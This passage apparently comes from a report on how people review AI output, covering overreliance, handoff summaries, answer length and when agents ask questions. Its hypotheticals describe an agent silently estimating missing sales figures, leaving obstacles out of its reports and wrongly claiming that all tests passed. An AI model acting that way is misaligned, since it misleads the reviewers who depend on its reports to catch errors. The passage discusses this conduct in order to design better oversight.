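The survey records what employees of one technology company say they want, but it does not show that people would catch more errors if they had it. Kim and colleagues' participants said they valued sources, but most never opened one. Ghosh and colleagues' participants preferred the questions associated with the most overreliance. Visible sources and limits are still worth having because reviewers need to see them to check them, but designers should measure how many faults people find with their help.

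### How the AI's conduct changes the check

An AI can make a check much harder by leaving something out. Suppose a manager asks an agent to compare this year's sales with last year's, and the agent cannot open last year's file. If it tells her, she can send the file and have the right comparison in a few minutes. If it estimates the missing figures without telling her, she receives a tidy table and has no particular reason to doubt it.

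Omissions also make reports that mention no problem less reliable. Suppose an agent meets a serious obstacle in ten of 100 tasks. If it discloses nine, one of the 91 reports without a warning omits an obstacle, about 1%. If it discloses five, five of 95 do, about 5%. The reviewer then has to examine every report without a warning more closely, although the agent's work has not changed.

A self-report is also AI output, so a claim that all the tests passed could be wrong. The testing software's own record is better evidence because the model did not write it. Rahman and colleagues want review tools to separate what the AI claims from what a person has validated, and to show what remains unresolved. They also propose judging coding agents by how much checking they create for reviewers. An agent gets no credit for clearly reporting a blocked step if a benchmark counts only finished tasks.

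Choudhuri and colleagues suggest attaching a short handoff summary to AI-assisted work. It would state who is accountable, what the AI contributed, who checked which parts, what questions remain, what the recipient should do next, and whether the work is rough exploration or ready to use. Unlike a bare "please verify" label, this would show the recipient where to start. The AI could draft the summary from the work history, and the sender would confirm and complete it. The researchers have not tested the idea, and a sender who approved the summary without reading it would only add another unchecked document.

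Length also affects how easy an output is to check. One Microsoft interviewee asked an AI for a summary and received "a totally new 9-page document". Extra text takes time to read and can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Kim and colleagues point out that developers often train language models on people's preferences, and that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers. In their experiment, adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. Training on these preferences could therefore make a model's mistakes more convincing, although the experiment did not compare models before and after such training.

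A short answer serves a reviewer best when it comes with the few facts it depends on and a way to reach the rest. The mistake about Brazil's population was easy to catch because the explanation included the two figures, and a bare "yes" would have hidden it.

An agent that runs into an ambiguity can ask, choose an interpretation and say so, or choose one silently. Some Microsoft employees wanted an AI to offer help or correct course unprompted, while others wanted it to wait. One respondent described having to do "damage control" after an AI acted too early. An interviewee wanted an AI to question a request to delete a shared code repository, but not to refuse instructions without a reason.

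A question from an agent is worth the interruption when the action is hard to undo or when only the user knows the answer. For smaller choices, the agent can usually just state its assumption. If it writes at the top of a report that it counted returned goods as sales, the reader can accept or correct that in seconds. Without that note, the reader may have to rebuild the total to find out.
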